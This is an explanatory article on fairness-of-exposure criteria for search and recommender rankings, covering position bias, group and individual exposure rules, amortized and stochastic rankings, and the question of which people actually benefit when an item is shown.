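# Fairness of exposure in rankings and the question of who benefits when an item is shown

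## Rankings, attention and the people behind an item

Fairness of exposure is a family of criteria for judging the ranked lists that search engines, online shops and recommender systems produce. The things ranked are called items, and an item may be a product listing, an article, a song or a job candidate's profile. The criteria treat viewers' attention as a resource, called exposure, and require a system to share it among items in proportion to their merit. Merit nearly always means relevance, or how well an item meets the searcher's need. Computer scientists worked out the main criteria around 2018, with job sites, room rentals and web search in mind. The interests at stake belong to people, not items, and it is often hard to tell from an item which people gain or lose when it appears.

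*Incentives for Item Duplication under Fair Ranking Policies* (Di Nunzio, Fabris and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a page of Amazon results for "controller" from February 19, 2021, in which the second and fourth results were near-duplicates. The repetition is a small nuisance for shoppers but matters more to sellers, because shoppers look mostly at the top of the page and one product held two of the top four places. The screenshot doesn't show whether a single seller posted both listings. If so, that seller had two chances at the sale, and another seller with an equally good controller moved down to make room. A fairness criterion that counts listings would entitle each of the two to a share of exposure, even though counting by seller might show that one seller received a double share.

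### Sorting by relevance

The searcher is the person who sees a ranking, even if they typed no query. Someone who opens a music app and sees a list of suggested songs is a searcher too. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses the standard probabilistic definition of relevance. If a job applicant has relevance 0.77, then 77% of the employers making that search would find the applicant relevant. The number depends on who is searching as well as on the applicant. For example, a programmer and a herpetologist who both type "python" probably want different pages (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022, *Fairness in Information Access Systems*).

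The traditional rule for ordering items, the Probability Ranking Principle, is to sort them by decreasing probability of relevance. The argument for it assumes that a list's value to searchers is the sum of each item's relevance times the attention its position gets. If two items have relevance 0.8 and 0.7, and the second position gets 63% as much attention as the first, the sum is 0.8 + 0.63 × 0.7, or 1.24, with the more relevant item on top. In the other order it is 0.7 + 0.63 × 0.8, or 1.20. Moving the more relevant item up increases the sum whenever attention falls with rank, so the fully sorted list has the most value to searchers.

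Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, examined the rule after another researcher, Cooper, questioned it. Robertson showed that it holds under certain assumptions and fails without them. The rule's main problem is that it scores each document independently of the others. A second copy of a perfect answer is as likely to be relevant as the first, but a searcher who has read the first gains almost nothing from the second.

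### How much position matters

Position bias is people's tendency to look mostly at the top of a ranking. It is hard to measure because the top results also tend to be the best, so clicks on them may reflect quality rather than position. Researchers get around this by changing the order of the results.

In a 2007 eye-tracking experiment, Pan and colleagues gave college students ten search tasks. Some students saw Google's results in their original order, some saw the first two swapped, and some saw them all in reverse order. The students trusted Google's ordering more than their own assessment of the results. This account comes from a later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, whose title states its finding.

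Shuffling the list completely is a stronger test. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018), higher positions still drew more clicks on average when the order was random. Relevance also affected clicks. Every position drew more clicks than usual when it held the most relevant recommendation, by 29% on average.

*Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes a similar randomisation, run on live searches at a marketplace where customers look for professionals to hire. The advantage of position fell steeply over the first few places, rose slightly at the 10th, near the bottom of the first page, and was almost flat from the 11th to the 19th. The bias was large, but much smaller than the company had previously estimated from unshuffled data. Using the old estimate, the company had given professionals in low places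 too much credit for each contact they received, and those in high places too little.

The steepness of that curve determines how much extra attention a small lead in relevance brings. Singh and Joachims imagine six applicants for a software engineering job: three men with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts every man above every woman. Under a commonly assumed curve, on which sixth place gets a little over a third of the attention of first, the men average 0.71 units of exposure and the women 0.39. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure for the women, though the women actually get about 45% less than the men. The average difference in relevance is 0.03, and they note that even this might come from bias among 3% of the employers, a problem they don't address.

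A steeper curve gives far more extreme results. Di Nunzio and colleagues simulated five items and a searcher who reads from the top and may stop at any point, but is more likely to stop after a relevant item. The best item was 1.25 times as relevant as the worst, but sorting by relevance gave it more than a thousand times as much attention as the worst. Both examples rest on assumed curves, so neither is an estimate of how unfair any real site is. If the true curve is flatter, as the marketplace engineers found theirs to be, there is less unfairness to correct. Whatever the curve's shape, a system that always returns the same order repeats the same gap in attention with every search.

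### Why positions are scarce

Only one item can take the top place in a list. Economists call a good like this rivalrous because one party's use of it leaves less for everyone else. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that a search is rivalrous on one side only. When a news site puts one journalist's article at the top, no other journalist can have that place, but a reader who gets excellent results usually takes nothing from the next reader. There are exceptions, such as a vacancy that only one applicant can fill or a small restaurant that an app recommends to too many people at once. In those cases, the job or the table is scarce, while the supply of good results is unchanged.

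If one group of searchers gets poor results, making everyone else's results worse helps nobody, and Ekstrand and colleagues warn against closing the gap that way. They would rather engineers work on the kinds of query where this group gets poor results. A remedy for the people who supply items has to take exposure from some of them to give more to others.

A system can, however, put different items first on different occasions, since the same search may come in thousands of times. Searchers will sometimes get a list that is not in the best order, but they lose little when the items are nearly equal. In the example of the six applicants, putting the three women first would lower the value of the list to employers by about 1%, by the same calculation that favours sorting.

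### Searchers, providers and subjects

Ekstrand and colleagues divide the people with the most obvious stake in a ranking into consumers, providers and subjects. Consumers are the people searching, who can complain of unfairness if, for instance, a job site shows women lower-paid openings than it shows men. Providers are the people and organisations that supply items, such as a musician whose songs would suit listeners as well as another artist's but reach far fewer of them. Subjects are the people, groups or places that items are about. Image searches for "CEO" have over-represented white men, giving searchers a false impression of who can run a company. That impression can harm women who neither took the pictures nor searched for them. Subjects can also suffer from too much visibility. Fabris, Purpura and colleagues (2020) note in *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* that some appear in contexts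 where they would rather not, while others are neglected or censored.

Who holds each role depends on the search. An employer is a provider when a site recommends vacancies and a searcher when the same site helps recruiters find candidates. In the recruiters' search, a candidate both supplies the profile and is the person it describes.

Many items have several providers. A song may involve a performer, session musicians, songwriters, a producer and a record label, and Ekstrand and colleagues note that fairness may mean something different to each. They found little research on what providers consider fair. Rankings also affect some people who take no part in the search, such as drivers who deliver for a restaurant app or residents of a side street where a navigation app sends traffic.

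### Fairness to providers and diversity of results

A ranking that is fair to providers can look much like a diverse one, since both may spread the top places around, but diversity is meant to help the searcher. Mixing snakes and software in the results for "python" guards against a wrong guess about what the searcher wants. Diversification also addresses the weakness Robertson identified, because it judges each item in light of the others. One well-known method, maximal marginal relevance, fills the list from the top and lowers the score of any candidate that resembles the items already in it.

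Diversifying a ranking can hurt a provider. Once one article on a story is ranked first, a second article on the same story may miss second place for the sake of variety, even if it is just as useful. A page could also cover ten topics using articles from a single publisher, which would be diverse but would not help other publishers. Singh and Joachims explain that diversification changes the measure of the searcher's benefit and then maximises that measure alone, while fairness keeps the measure unchanged and limits what a system may do to the items to maximise it. Ekstrand and colleagues accept that diversity techniques may help providers, but they want the results judged by whether providers got a fair chance.

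Fairness to the people an item depicts may require variety within each list. Musicians may be content to take turns across many searches, but someone who sees a single page of male executives gets a skewed picture, whatever the next person sees. In other cases, fairness and variety conflict. Di Nunzio and colleagues found in their simulation that rankings designed for fairness rewarded copied listings more than rankings by relevance alone did.

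### From the politics of search to exposure

Concern about who gets seen predates the exposure criteria by almost two decades. In *Shaping the web*, first published in 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued that search engines raise political as well as technical issues. They suggested that search engines systematically exclude some sites and types of site and give prominence to others, partly by design and partly by accident. By the time of *The Politics of Search* (2010), a retrospective on the decade after that article, the debate had come to include the regulation of search engines.

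Ekstrand and colleagues survey other attempts to measure the problem. In 2002, Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi proposed a score for how far a search engine departs from an ideal exposure of content. Vaughan and Thelwall pointed out in 2004 that search engines were under-indexing Chinese web pages, which put those pages at a disadvantage before any ranking. In 2008, Azzopardi and Vinay introduced retrievability, which is roughly how easily a document can turn up at all.

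Around 2017 researchers began applying ideas from fairness in machine learning to rankings, at first mostly by counting how many members of each group appeared near the top. Yang and Stoyanovich compared each group's share of the top ten, the top twenty and so on. Zehlike and colleagues required a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, to have a minimum share of the top results at every cutoff. Singh and Joachims allocated exposure instead of counting places, and showed how to tie it to relevance. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, working independently, proposed in the same year that the attention each item receives should match its relevance over a long series of rankings.

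This also changed the argument about neutral search engines, which many people thought should rank by relevance and nothing else. Singh and Joachims asked whether such an engine has to sort items by relevance. It could instead give each item exposure in proportion to its relevance. That also depends on relevance alone, but it does not give most of the attention to an item that is only slightly more relevant than the others.

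These criteria often apply to individual items, and Di Nunzio and colleagues noticed a problem with this when considering duplicates. If equally relevant items deserve equal exposure, two copies of a listing deserve more between them than one. *Fair ranking* (2022), a critical review of the field, has since used this case to show how providers could manipulate such criteria. To Di Nunzio and colleagues, the extra exposure seemed unfair to providers who had not copied anything, especially if both copies benefit the same provider. But an objective defined over items does not account for who is behind each copy. They concluded that the reasoning behind a fair ranking should consider whoever benefits from an item's exposure. Those people would be fairly easy to identify for the two controllers on Amazon. They expected more difficulty with collections of documents, where the writer, the publisher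 and the subject may all have a stake in the same page.

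## How exposure-based criteria define a fair ranking

An item's exposure depends on where a system places it and on how much attention people pay to each place. Let P(i, j) be the probability that item i appears at position j, and let v(j) be the attention that position j receives, usually the fraction of searchers who look there. Singh and Joachims define exposure as a sum over all N positions:

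Exposure(i) = P(i, 1) × v(1) + P(i, 2) × v(2) + … + P(i, N) × v(N)

Suppose an item comes first in half of all rankings and second in the other half, and second place gets 63% as much attention as first. Its exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.63, or about 0.82. If a system always returns the same order, each item's exposure is the attention its position gets. The definition has hardly changed since 2018, and *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) still uses it to train ranking models.

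The attention curve is usually assumed. A common choice for position j is 1/log(1 + j), which, with logarithms to base 2, gives the first six positions 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. On this curve, attention depends only on position. Heuss and Sarvi (2022) point out in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* that the items in a list can also affect how much attention the others get, which makes exposure impossible to estimate reliably for some orders. Their method looks for fair combinations of rankings that avoid those orders, and it produced far fewer such orders without making the results less useful or less fair.

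### Why a single order is not enough

If equally relevant items deserve equal exposure, no fixed order can be fair to two of them, because one must rank above the other. Comparing groups instead of individual items doesn't solve this. In the example of the six job applicants, three men and three women, the group that holds first place always gets more exposure on average. Even if its other two members take the two lowest places, its average exposure is 12% higher than the other group's.

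Systems can avoid this problem by varying the order. A stochastic ranking draws each list at random from chosen probabilities, so that exposure matches the intended shares on average. With amortized fairness, a system can track the exposure each item has received and make up for shortfalls in later lists. Random draws can stray from the intended proportions when there are few searches, just as a fair coin tossed ten times gives exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time. Kletti, Renders and Loiseau therefore prefer a fixed schedule that spaces the different orders evenly (*Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings*, 2022).

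Either way, the lists are fair only on average, which may not be enough in some settings. Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of job candidates, where every list might have to be fair to protected groups. An employer with one vacancy may look at only one list, and the applicants at the bottom of it gain nothing from lists that nobody saw. Results that change between searches could also annoy searchers. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the random draw to the searcher's identity, so that a person who repeats a search gets the same list.

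### Computing a fair set of rankings

Six applicants can appear in 720 orders, and 20 applicants in more than two quintillion, which is too many for a computer to try. Singh and Joachims work instead with the table of probabilities P(i, j), which has only 36 entries for six applicants. Each row must add up to 1 because every applicant appears somewhere, and each column must add up to 1 because every position holds one applicant. Mathematicians call such a table doubly stochastic.

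Ranking quality (relevance times exposure, summed over the items) is linear in the entries of the table, meaning that no entry is multiplied by another. Many fairness rules are linear too. For these rules, linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity within linear limits, can find the fair table with the highest quality.

The table contains probabilities, but a system has to show actual lists. The Birkhoff-von Neumann decomposition converts the table into a set of weighted orders, which is possible because every doubly stochastic table is a weighted average of plain orders. The computer picks an order in which every placement has a probability above zero, gives it a weight equal to the smallest of those probabilities, and subtracts that weight from each of them. It repeats this with what is left until nothing remains. The weights then add up to 1, and the system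 shows each order with a probability equal to its weight.

This takes at most (N − 1)² + 1 orders, which is 26 for six items and 9,802 for a hundred. Kletti and colleagues reduced the maximum to N by working with the exposures themselves instead of the full table. They can compute every best trade-off between quality and fairness in less time than a linear program takes to find one. Their geometry also shows that, when attention depends only on position, target exposures are achievable if and only if they add up to the total attention available and no group of k items is due more than the top k positions supply.

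Plackett-Luce sampling is a simpler way to randomise a ranking. The system draws the top item with a probability proportional to its relevance score, then draws the second from the remaining items in the same way, and so on. Raising the scores to a power α controls the randomness. At α = 0 every order is equally likely, and at high values the items nearly always appear in order of score. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) compared this method with swapping random pairs of items. At every level of inequality in exposure, Plackett-Luce sampling directed more of the exposure to relevant items. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) applies the same technique to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using documents found by a search.

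### Three criteria for groups

Singh and Joachims propose three criteria for comparing two groups. Exposure(G) is the average exposure of a group's members, and Merit(G) is their average relevance. They assume that a searcher clicks on an item when they look at it and find it relevant, so the chance of a click is exposure times relevance. Clicks(G) is the average of this chance across the group's members.

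- Equal exposure: Exposure(men) = Exposure(women)
- Exposure proportional to merit: Exposure(men) / Merit(men) = Exposure(women) / Merit(women)
- Clicks proportional to merit: Clicks(men) / Merit(men) = Clicks(women) / Merit(women)

Singh and Joachims call these demographic parity, disparate treatment and disparate impact, after concepts of discrimination in law and machine learning.

They test the criteria on the six applicants, this time with relevance running from 0.81 down to 0.76. Sorting by relevance again gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. The men's average merit is 0.80 and the women's is 0.77. The men therefore get about 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of merit as the women, while in a fair ranking the ratio would be 1.

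Equal exposure reduces ranking quality for employers only slightly here, from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or about 0.4%. (These two figures are for relevances from 0.82 to 0.77, but the loss is the same for 0.81 to 0.76.) One optimal solution uses just two lists that alternate between men and women, with the most relevant of each sex first. One list starts with a man and the other with a woman, and the system tosses a fair coin to choose between them. To make exposure proportional to merit, it can use the same two lists but show the one that starts with a man 57% of the time. With relevances from 0.81 to 0.76, the best ranking under each rule is as follows.

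| Rule | Men's average exposure | Women's average exposure | Loss of ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 0.71 | 0.39 | none |
| Equal exposure | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.43% |
| Exposure proportional to merit | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.39% |
| Clicks proportional to merit | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.43% |

Equal exposure lowers ranking quality far more when the groups differ widely in relevance. Singh and Joachims consider a case where the women's relevances are only 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Because equal exposure does not depend on relevance, the same two lists would still be optimal, and every second applicant in them would be nearly useless to employers. By the same formula, ranking quality would fall by about 21%.

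In that case, exposure could not be proportional to merit. The men would merit about 40 times as much exposure as the women but would get only 1.82 times as much even with all three on top, so the linear program has no solution. Singh and Joachims note that adding items to the list, either from the more relevant group or from neither group, can make the rule achievable again.

The ratio of 1.75 comes from an invented example. "Fairness of Exposure in Rankings" reports much less unfairness in real data, a set of news articles from two sources with readers' ratings as the measure of relevance. Sorting by relevance already made exposure almost proportional to merit, and enforcing that rule barely affected quality. Requiring equal exposure had a larger effect, moving the lower-placed source's first article from fifth place to first or second.

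### Applying the criteria to single items

A group average can hide large differences between members. When a man leads 57% of the lists, the most relevant man (relevance 0.81) gets 0.84 units of exposure and the third man (0.79) gets 0.37, the same kind of gap that seemed unfair between men and women. Singh and Joachims acknowledge this and suggest adding rules for other groups or, at the extreme, treating every item as a group of one. Exposure proportional to merit would then give each of the six applicants between 0.53 and 0.57.

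The rule about clicks breaks down when every item is its own group. An item's clicks are its exposure times its relevance, so the rule becomes

Exposure(i) × Relevance(i) = c × Relevance(i)

with the same constant c for every item. Relevance cancels out, and every item with any relevance at all must get exposure c. A page that 90% of searchers would find useful gets no more exposure than one that 5% would. Singh and Joachims doubted that the rule makes sense for individuals, since only something like a uniformly random order would satisfy it. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) rejects it for the same reason and looks for other ways to judge what each item gains from exposure.

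The cancellation also affects groups. Dividing a group's clicks by its merit gives its average exposure, weighted by each member's relevance. The rule therefore requires equal exposure for both groups, using a slightly different average, which is why its row in the table looks the same as the equal-exposure row.

Exposure proportional to merit has a different problem with single items, which is that it is often impossible. Take two items with relevance 0.9 and 0.3, and two positions with attention 1 and 0.63. Exact proportionality would give them 1.22 and 0.41, but no position supplies more than 1. In a later paper, Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, replaced the equation with a one-sided limit:

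Exposure(i) / Merit(i) ≤ Exposure(j) / Merit(j), whenever Merit(i) ≥ Merit(j) > 0

An item with more merit can't get more than its proportional share of exposure, but an item with less merit can, because the surplus attention has to go to some item. Sorting the two items by relevance now counts as fair, because the better item gets 1.11 units of exposure per unit of merit and the lower-merit item gets 2.1. The system still maximises ranking quality, which keeps weak items from rising further than necessary.

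The 2019 paper also leaves the definition of merit open. Merit could be relevance, its square, or its square root. If one item is three times as relevant as another, it would deserve three times as much exposure under the first definition, nine times under the second, and about 1.7 times under the third. A small change to the definition can therefore matter more than the choice between criteria, and the mathematics doesn't determine which definition is right.

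The ratio of exposure to relevance is also undefined for items with zero relevance. Oosterhuis and colleagues describe a version that avoids the division by penalising any difference between Exposure(i) × Relevance(j) and Exposure(j) × Relevance(i). If j is irrelevant and i is not, any exposure for j adds to the penalty.

### Totals over many rankings

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, start from single items. A ranking has equity of attention if every item's attention is in the same proportion to its relevance. Hardly any single ranking could satisfy this, so they apply it to totals. Let A(i) be the attention an item has received over a series of rankings, and R(i) its relevance added up over the same series. Amortized equity of attention requires that

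A(i) / R(i) is the same for every item i

Biega and colleagues rescale attention and relevance so that each adds up to 1 within a ranking. Perfect fairness then means that A(i) equals R(i), and they measure departures from it by adding up the gaps:

Unfairness = |A(1) − R(1)| + |A(2) − R(2)| + … + |A(n) − R(n)|

For each search, the system chooses the order that minimizes the running total of unfairness while keeping ranking quality to at least a set fraction θ of the best available. It doesn't require information about future searches. When θ is 1, the system can only reorder tied items, and when θ is 0, it can use any order.

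Biega and colleagues tried this on Airbnb listings from Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as relevance and repeating the same ranking 20,000 times. When they sorted by rating every time, unfairness grew steadily. When they reordered the listings with no limit on the loss of quality, unfairness stopped growing and fell almost to zero at regular intervals. Many listings tied for the top rating, so the first reshuffles did not lower the ranking's quality. But in artificial data where relevance dropped exponentially and only first place got any attention, requiring even half of the best possible quality made it impossible to be fairer than sorting by relevance.

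These were simulations that used ratings to represent what searchers wanted and assumed an attention curve. The approach also works only if the same items come up repeatedly. In a test on StackExchange questions and answers, each answerer appeared in relatively few rankings, and Biega and colleagues concluded that achieving fairness would take a longer period. Still, *Beyond Exposure* (2026) describes accumulated exposure in proportion to relevance as the most common fairness measure in online ranking algorithms.

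A single total doesn't show who bears the unfairness, because one badly neglected item can count the same as many slightly neglected ones. In *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared methods for sharing out exposure among providers on three real datasets. The order of the methods from fairest to least fair changed repeatedly as the researchers shifted the emphasis from the least exposed providers to the most exposed. A claim that one method is fairer than another may therefore depend on the formula used to score them.

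### Distance from an ideal

Diaz and colleagues don't require exposure to be proportional to anything. Their principle is that, for a given search, items of the same relevance should have the same expected exposure. The ideal system would put more relevant items above less relevant ones and shuffle the ties, so that items of equal relevance share their positions evenly. If e(i) is an item's actual exposure and e*(i) its exposure under the ideal system, the expected exposure loss is

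Loss = (e(1) − e*(1))² + (e(2) − e*(2))² + … + (e(n) − e*(n))²

Suppose two of four items are relevant, and attention halves at each position, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Ideally, each relevant item would get an average exposure of 0.75 and each irrelevant one about 0.19. A fixed list with the relevant items on top has a loss of 0.13, because one item in each pair gets more exposure than the other. Shuffling all four items makes their average exposure equal but has a loss of 0.32, because the irrelevant items get as much exposure as the relevant ones.

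Multiplying out the squares separates these two faults. One part of the loss, the sum of e(i)², rises as exposure becomes more unequal. Another part, −2 times the sum of e(i) × e*(i), falls as more exposure goes to relevant items. Diaz and colleagues found that systems that did better on one part usually did worse on the other. A neural network trained directly on this loss scored 3.9% better on their summary measure of the trade-off than networks trained in the usual ways.

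Unlike proportional exposure, this ideal is always achievable if the relevance scores are right, because it is itself a set of rankings. But the loss can depend heavily on how finely those scores distinguish items. If all six job applicants count as equally relevant, each should get 0.55 units of exposure, and the sorted list has a loss of 0.29. If 0.81 and 0.80 count as different grades of relevance, the sorted list is the ideal and its loss is zero. The principle gives equally relevant applicants equal exposure, but a lead of 0.01 can still justify a large gap. If exposure were proportional to merit, an applicant with that lead would get about 1% more exposure.

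### Fair totals on the wrong searches

Biega and colleagues add up attention and relevance separately, so a ranking can count as fair even if it shows items to the wrong people. For example, a site for hiring tradespeople might list one plumber and one electrician and receive 100 searches for each trade. If people look only at the first result, and the site shows the electrician to everyone who wants a plumber and vice versa, each tradesperson has 100 units of relevance and receives 100 units of attention. Unfairness is zero, though no searcher finds the right person and neither tradesperson is likely to get any work.

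Ekstrand and colleagues point out this weakness. Biega and colleagues' own system would not produce such an extreme result, because the limit on quality loss rules it out for any θ above zero. But it could still produce milder versions, making up an item's shortfall in attention on searches where the item is a mediocre answer, as long as quality stays above the limit.

To prevent this, Diaz and colleagues measure exposure separately for each search. The electrician's appearances in searches for plumbers then count against the system and can't make up for missing appearances elsewhere. But a system can even out exposure within a search only if people make that search many times. Ekstrand and colleagues note that this is hard to apply to recommendations, where each person's list answers a need more or less unique to them. An item placed low by chance in one list could only make up the lost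 exposure in a different one. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (2020), which reports on a 2019 evaluation of search systems, calculates authors' exposure both within each query and across all queries.

Groups have a similar problem even within one search. If the women in a list are due a certain average exposure, a system can provide it by promoting the least relevant women. Singh and Joachims avoid this by maximising ranking quality at the same time, but someone who checks only whether the criterion holds would not notice a system doing it. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest measuring how far each item's exposure is from its target before combining the results by group. The calculation has to use absolute or squared differences, because otherwise one woman's excess would cancel out another's shortfall.

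## The unstated premises about benefit

Suppose a system satisfies a fairness criterion perfectly, and every item gets exposure in exact proportion to its relevance. That alone doesn't show that the system treats anyone fairly, because a listing or an article has no interests of its own. Getting from items to people takes an argument, and papers on fair ranking rarely spell it out. In full, it would go roughly like this:

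1. Every item gets exposure in proportion to its relevance.
2. Exposure is good for someone.
3. Each item stands for exactly one such person.
4. That person's benefit rises in step with exposure, so twice the exposure brings twice the benefit.
5. An item's relevance measures what that person deserves for it.
6. If a person has several items, what they deserve is the total for all of them.
7. Therefore, everyone benefits in proportion to what they deserve.

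### What the founding papers state

Singh and Joachims say that exposure is good for people. They connect it to an applicant's chance of an interview, an Airbnb host's ability to rent out a property and a writer's chance of finding readers. But they describe fairness as a matter of the "rights of the items", and their mathematics deals only with items and groups of items. Two of their three criteria are based on relevance, but they don't argue that relevance measures what anyone deserves. They let the choice of criterion depend on the application.

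Biega and colleagues treat exposure as something to be deserved. They call relevance "a proxy for worthiness" and borrow the idea of equity from psychology and economics, where it means that what people get out should be proportional to what they put in. They are less clear about whose worthiness they mean. The things they rank may be people, hotels or songs, and with songs they worry about artists missing out on royalties. In their test on Airbnb data, each listing counts separately, so a host with three apartments counts three times. In their StackExchange test, they rank the people who wrote the answers.

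They also note that a system could total the attention and relevance of all the items from one brand or website, but bigger organisations would then get more exposure. They call the fairness of this "a policy issue" and don't discuss it further.

Neither paper defends the premise that benefit rises in step with exposure. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026) find in *Equity vs. Equality* that most later work also assumes this, and assumes that every provider gains equally from being seen. Li and colleagues still assume that each item has exactly one provider, although songs and news articles usually have several.

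### Who gains in the three original examples

Singh and Joachims introduce their criteria with three examples: job candidates, pictures of chief executives, and speakers looking for listeners. They present all three as problems of fairness to items, but different people stand to gain in each.

Exposure of a job candidate's profile benefits the candidate, because the profile represents one person, who wants employers to see it.

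The pictures of chief executives are different, because searchers may treat the results as a sample of the real world. More pictures of women would give those searchers a truer impression of who runs companies, and might help women who hope to become executives. This argument has little to do with benefits to the photographers or the executives in the pictures. It gives no reason to favor one picture of a female executive over another, since any of them would correct the impression equally well. The users are among the main people the change is meant to help, even though Singh and Joachims say that fairer results may mean "a drop in utility to the users".

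In the third example, the item is a piece of writing or other speech. Showing it mainly benefits whoever produced it, though willing listeners gain too. Relevance suits this case well because it can measure the share of searchers who would be willing to listen. But if free speech gives people a claim to be heard, it isn't obvious that a speaker with fifty pages has fifty times the claim of a speaker with one.

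A system could give exposure in proportion to relevance in all three cases, but this would mean a fair chance at a job in one, an accurate picture of the world in another, and access to an audience in the third.

### Relevance as a measure of desert

Relevance was designed to help searchers, and Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, question whether it can also measure what the ranked people deserve. They suspect that researchers use it this way as "a choice of convenience". They also ask whose value counts if worthiness means the value of giving someone attention. A job seeker gains from being seen by employers who are likely to hire them, while an employer gains from seeing qualified people who are likely to stay. The same profile can therefore get different scores depending on whose benefit is measured.

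It is also unclear why relevant items should get more exposure at all. Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish several principles of fair distribution, including reward, which gives more to people who contribute more, and fitness, which gives goods to whoever can make the best use of them. They think search systems mostly follow the fitness principle. But if the aim is only to put attention where it is most useful to searchers, sorting by relevance already does that. Justifying a shift of exposure from the top item to a slightly less relevant one requires something like the reward principle, and relevance then has to measure a contribution.

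Even someone who accepts relevance as the right measure needs accurate scores. Balagopalan and colleagues list five conditions that relevance scores should meet before a system uses them to allocate exposure: credibility, consistency, stability, comparability and availability. In simulations with scores inferred from clicks, they found problems with comparability and availability. Clicks give information only about items that people saw, so good scores may not exist for most of a collection. The scores also may not show accurately how much more relevant one item is than another. Sorting doesn't need that accuracy, because two items with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 go in the same order as two with 0.8 and 0.4. Under proportional exposure, however, the better item is due 14% more exposure in the first case and 100% more in the second.

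### From fair items to fair totals

Papers can reasonably say nothing about beneficiaries if fairness to items automatically produces fairness to everyone connected with them, because a system then doesn't need to know who those people are. Several papers suggest something like this. Ekstrand and colleagues note that researchers often calculate fairness for items without totalling it by provider, and that "in practice there is little difference". *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (2023) treats the items themselves as a class of stakeholders and says the analysis extends easily to providers. According to *Towards Fair RAG* (2024), a study of search systems that supply documents to language models, fairness to items and fairness to providers are closely linked because unfair treatment of items can lead to unfair pay for their providers. Biega and colleagues point out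 that if attention is proportional to relevance for every individual, it is also proportional for every group.

Attribution weights make this defence precise. Let w(b, d) be the share of item d's exposure that counts for person b. A seller might have a weight of 1 for their own listing and 0 for everyone else's. Two co-authors of an article might have 0.5 each, or 1 each if exposure benefits each of them as much as it would a sole author. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) describes an evaluation of search systems that gave each co-author full weight, so an author's exposure was the total for every document that included them. Ekstrand and colleagues describe similar weights for items that belong partly to several groups, but those weights record group membership, not how much a person gains.

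A person's benefit and merit are then weighted sums over all n items:

Benefit(b) = w(b, 1) × Exposure(1) + … + w(b, n) × Exposure(n)

Merit(b) = w(b, 1) × Merit(1) + … + w(b, n) × Merit(n)

Now suppose the system is fair to items, so that Exposure(d) = c × Merit(d) for every item, with the same constant c. Then:

Benefit(b) = w(b, 1) × c × Merit(1) + … + w(b, n) × c × Merit(n)

= c × Merit(b)

Everyone gets the same benefit per unit of merit, whatever their weights are. Suppose three articles, A, B and C, have relevance 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and three positions receive attention 1, 0.63 and 0.50. By varying the order, a system can give the articles average exposures of 0.85, 0.71 and 0.57, so c, the ratio of exposure to relevance, is 1.42 for each article.

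| Person or organisation | Benefit | Merit | Benefit per unit of merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of A and C | 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.42 |
| Writer of B | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1.42 |
| Publisher of A and B | 1.56 | 1.1 | 1.42 |
| Charity that C describes favourably (weight 0.5) | 0.28 | 0.2 | 1.42 |

The system didn't need to be told who wrote or published anything. This is an advantage because websites often lack reliable information about that. The same reasoning applies to the ideal exposures that Diaz and colleagues use. If every item gets its ideal exposure, every weighted sum of exposures also matches its ideal.

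### What the proof needs

The proof is correct, but it relies on assumptions built into the two formulas. One is that benefit is linear: each extra unit of exposure does as much good as the one before. If a writer with four times the exposure gained only twice the benefit, a fair share of exposure would no longer be a fair share of benefit. *Beyond Exposure* makes a related objection, that equal exposure can bring unequal income when it comes at different times or places.

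The proof also uses the same weights for benefit and merit. If a ghostwriter does all the work on article A but a celebrity's name appears on it, the celebrity's weight is 1 for benefit and 0 for merit, and the ghostwriter's weights are the reverse. Even when the article gets exactly the exposure it is due, the ghostwriter gets none of the benefit.

Weights can differ in less dramatic ways. In the model that Tu and colleagues propose, a provider gains one amount each time someone looks at an item and another each time someone buys it:

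Gain from an item = Exposure × (value of a view + Relevance × value of a sale)

A new brand may care most about being seen, while an established one may care more about sales. If every provider values a view at 1 and a sale at 0, and should gain in proportion to the average relevance of its items, the model becomes ordinary exposure fairness. With other values, two providers whose items have the same relevance and exposure can gain very different amounts. Tu and colleagues have the platform collect these values in advance, for example from prices, production costs or what a provider would pay for promotion, so the platform has to find out about the providers, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

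Adding up the merit of a person's items rewards people for having more items. Imagine two musicians whose songs all have relevance 0.5, one with ten songs and the other with one. Treating the songs fairly gives each song the same exposure, so the first musician gets ten times as much in total. This counts as fair when merit is added up, because the first musician's total merit is also ten times as large. But if musicians deserve exposure for how good their songs are, regardless of how many they have, the two should get the same amount.

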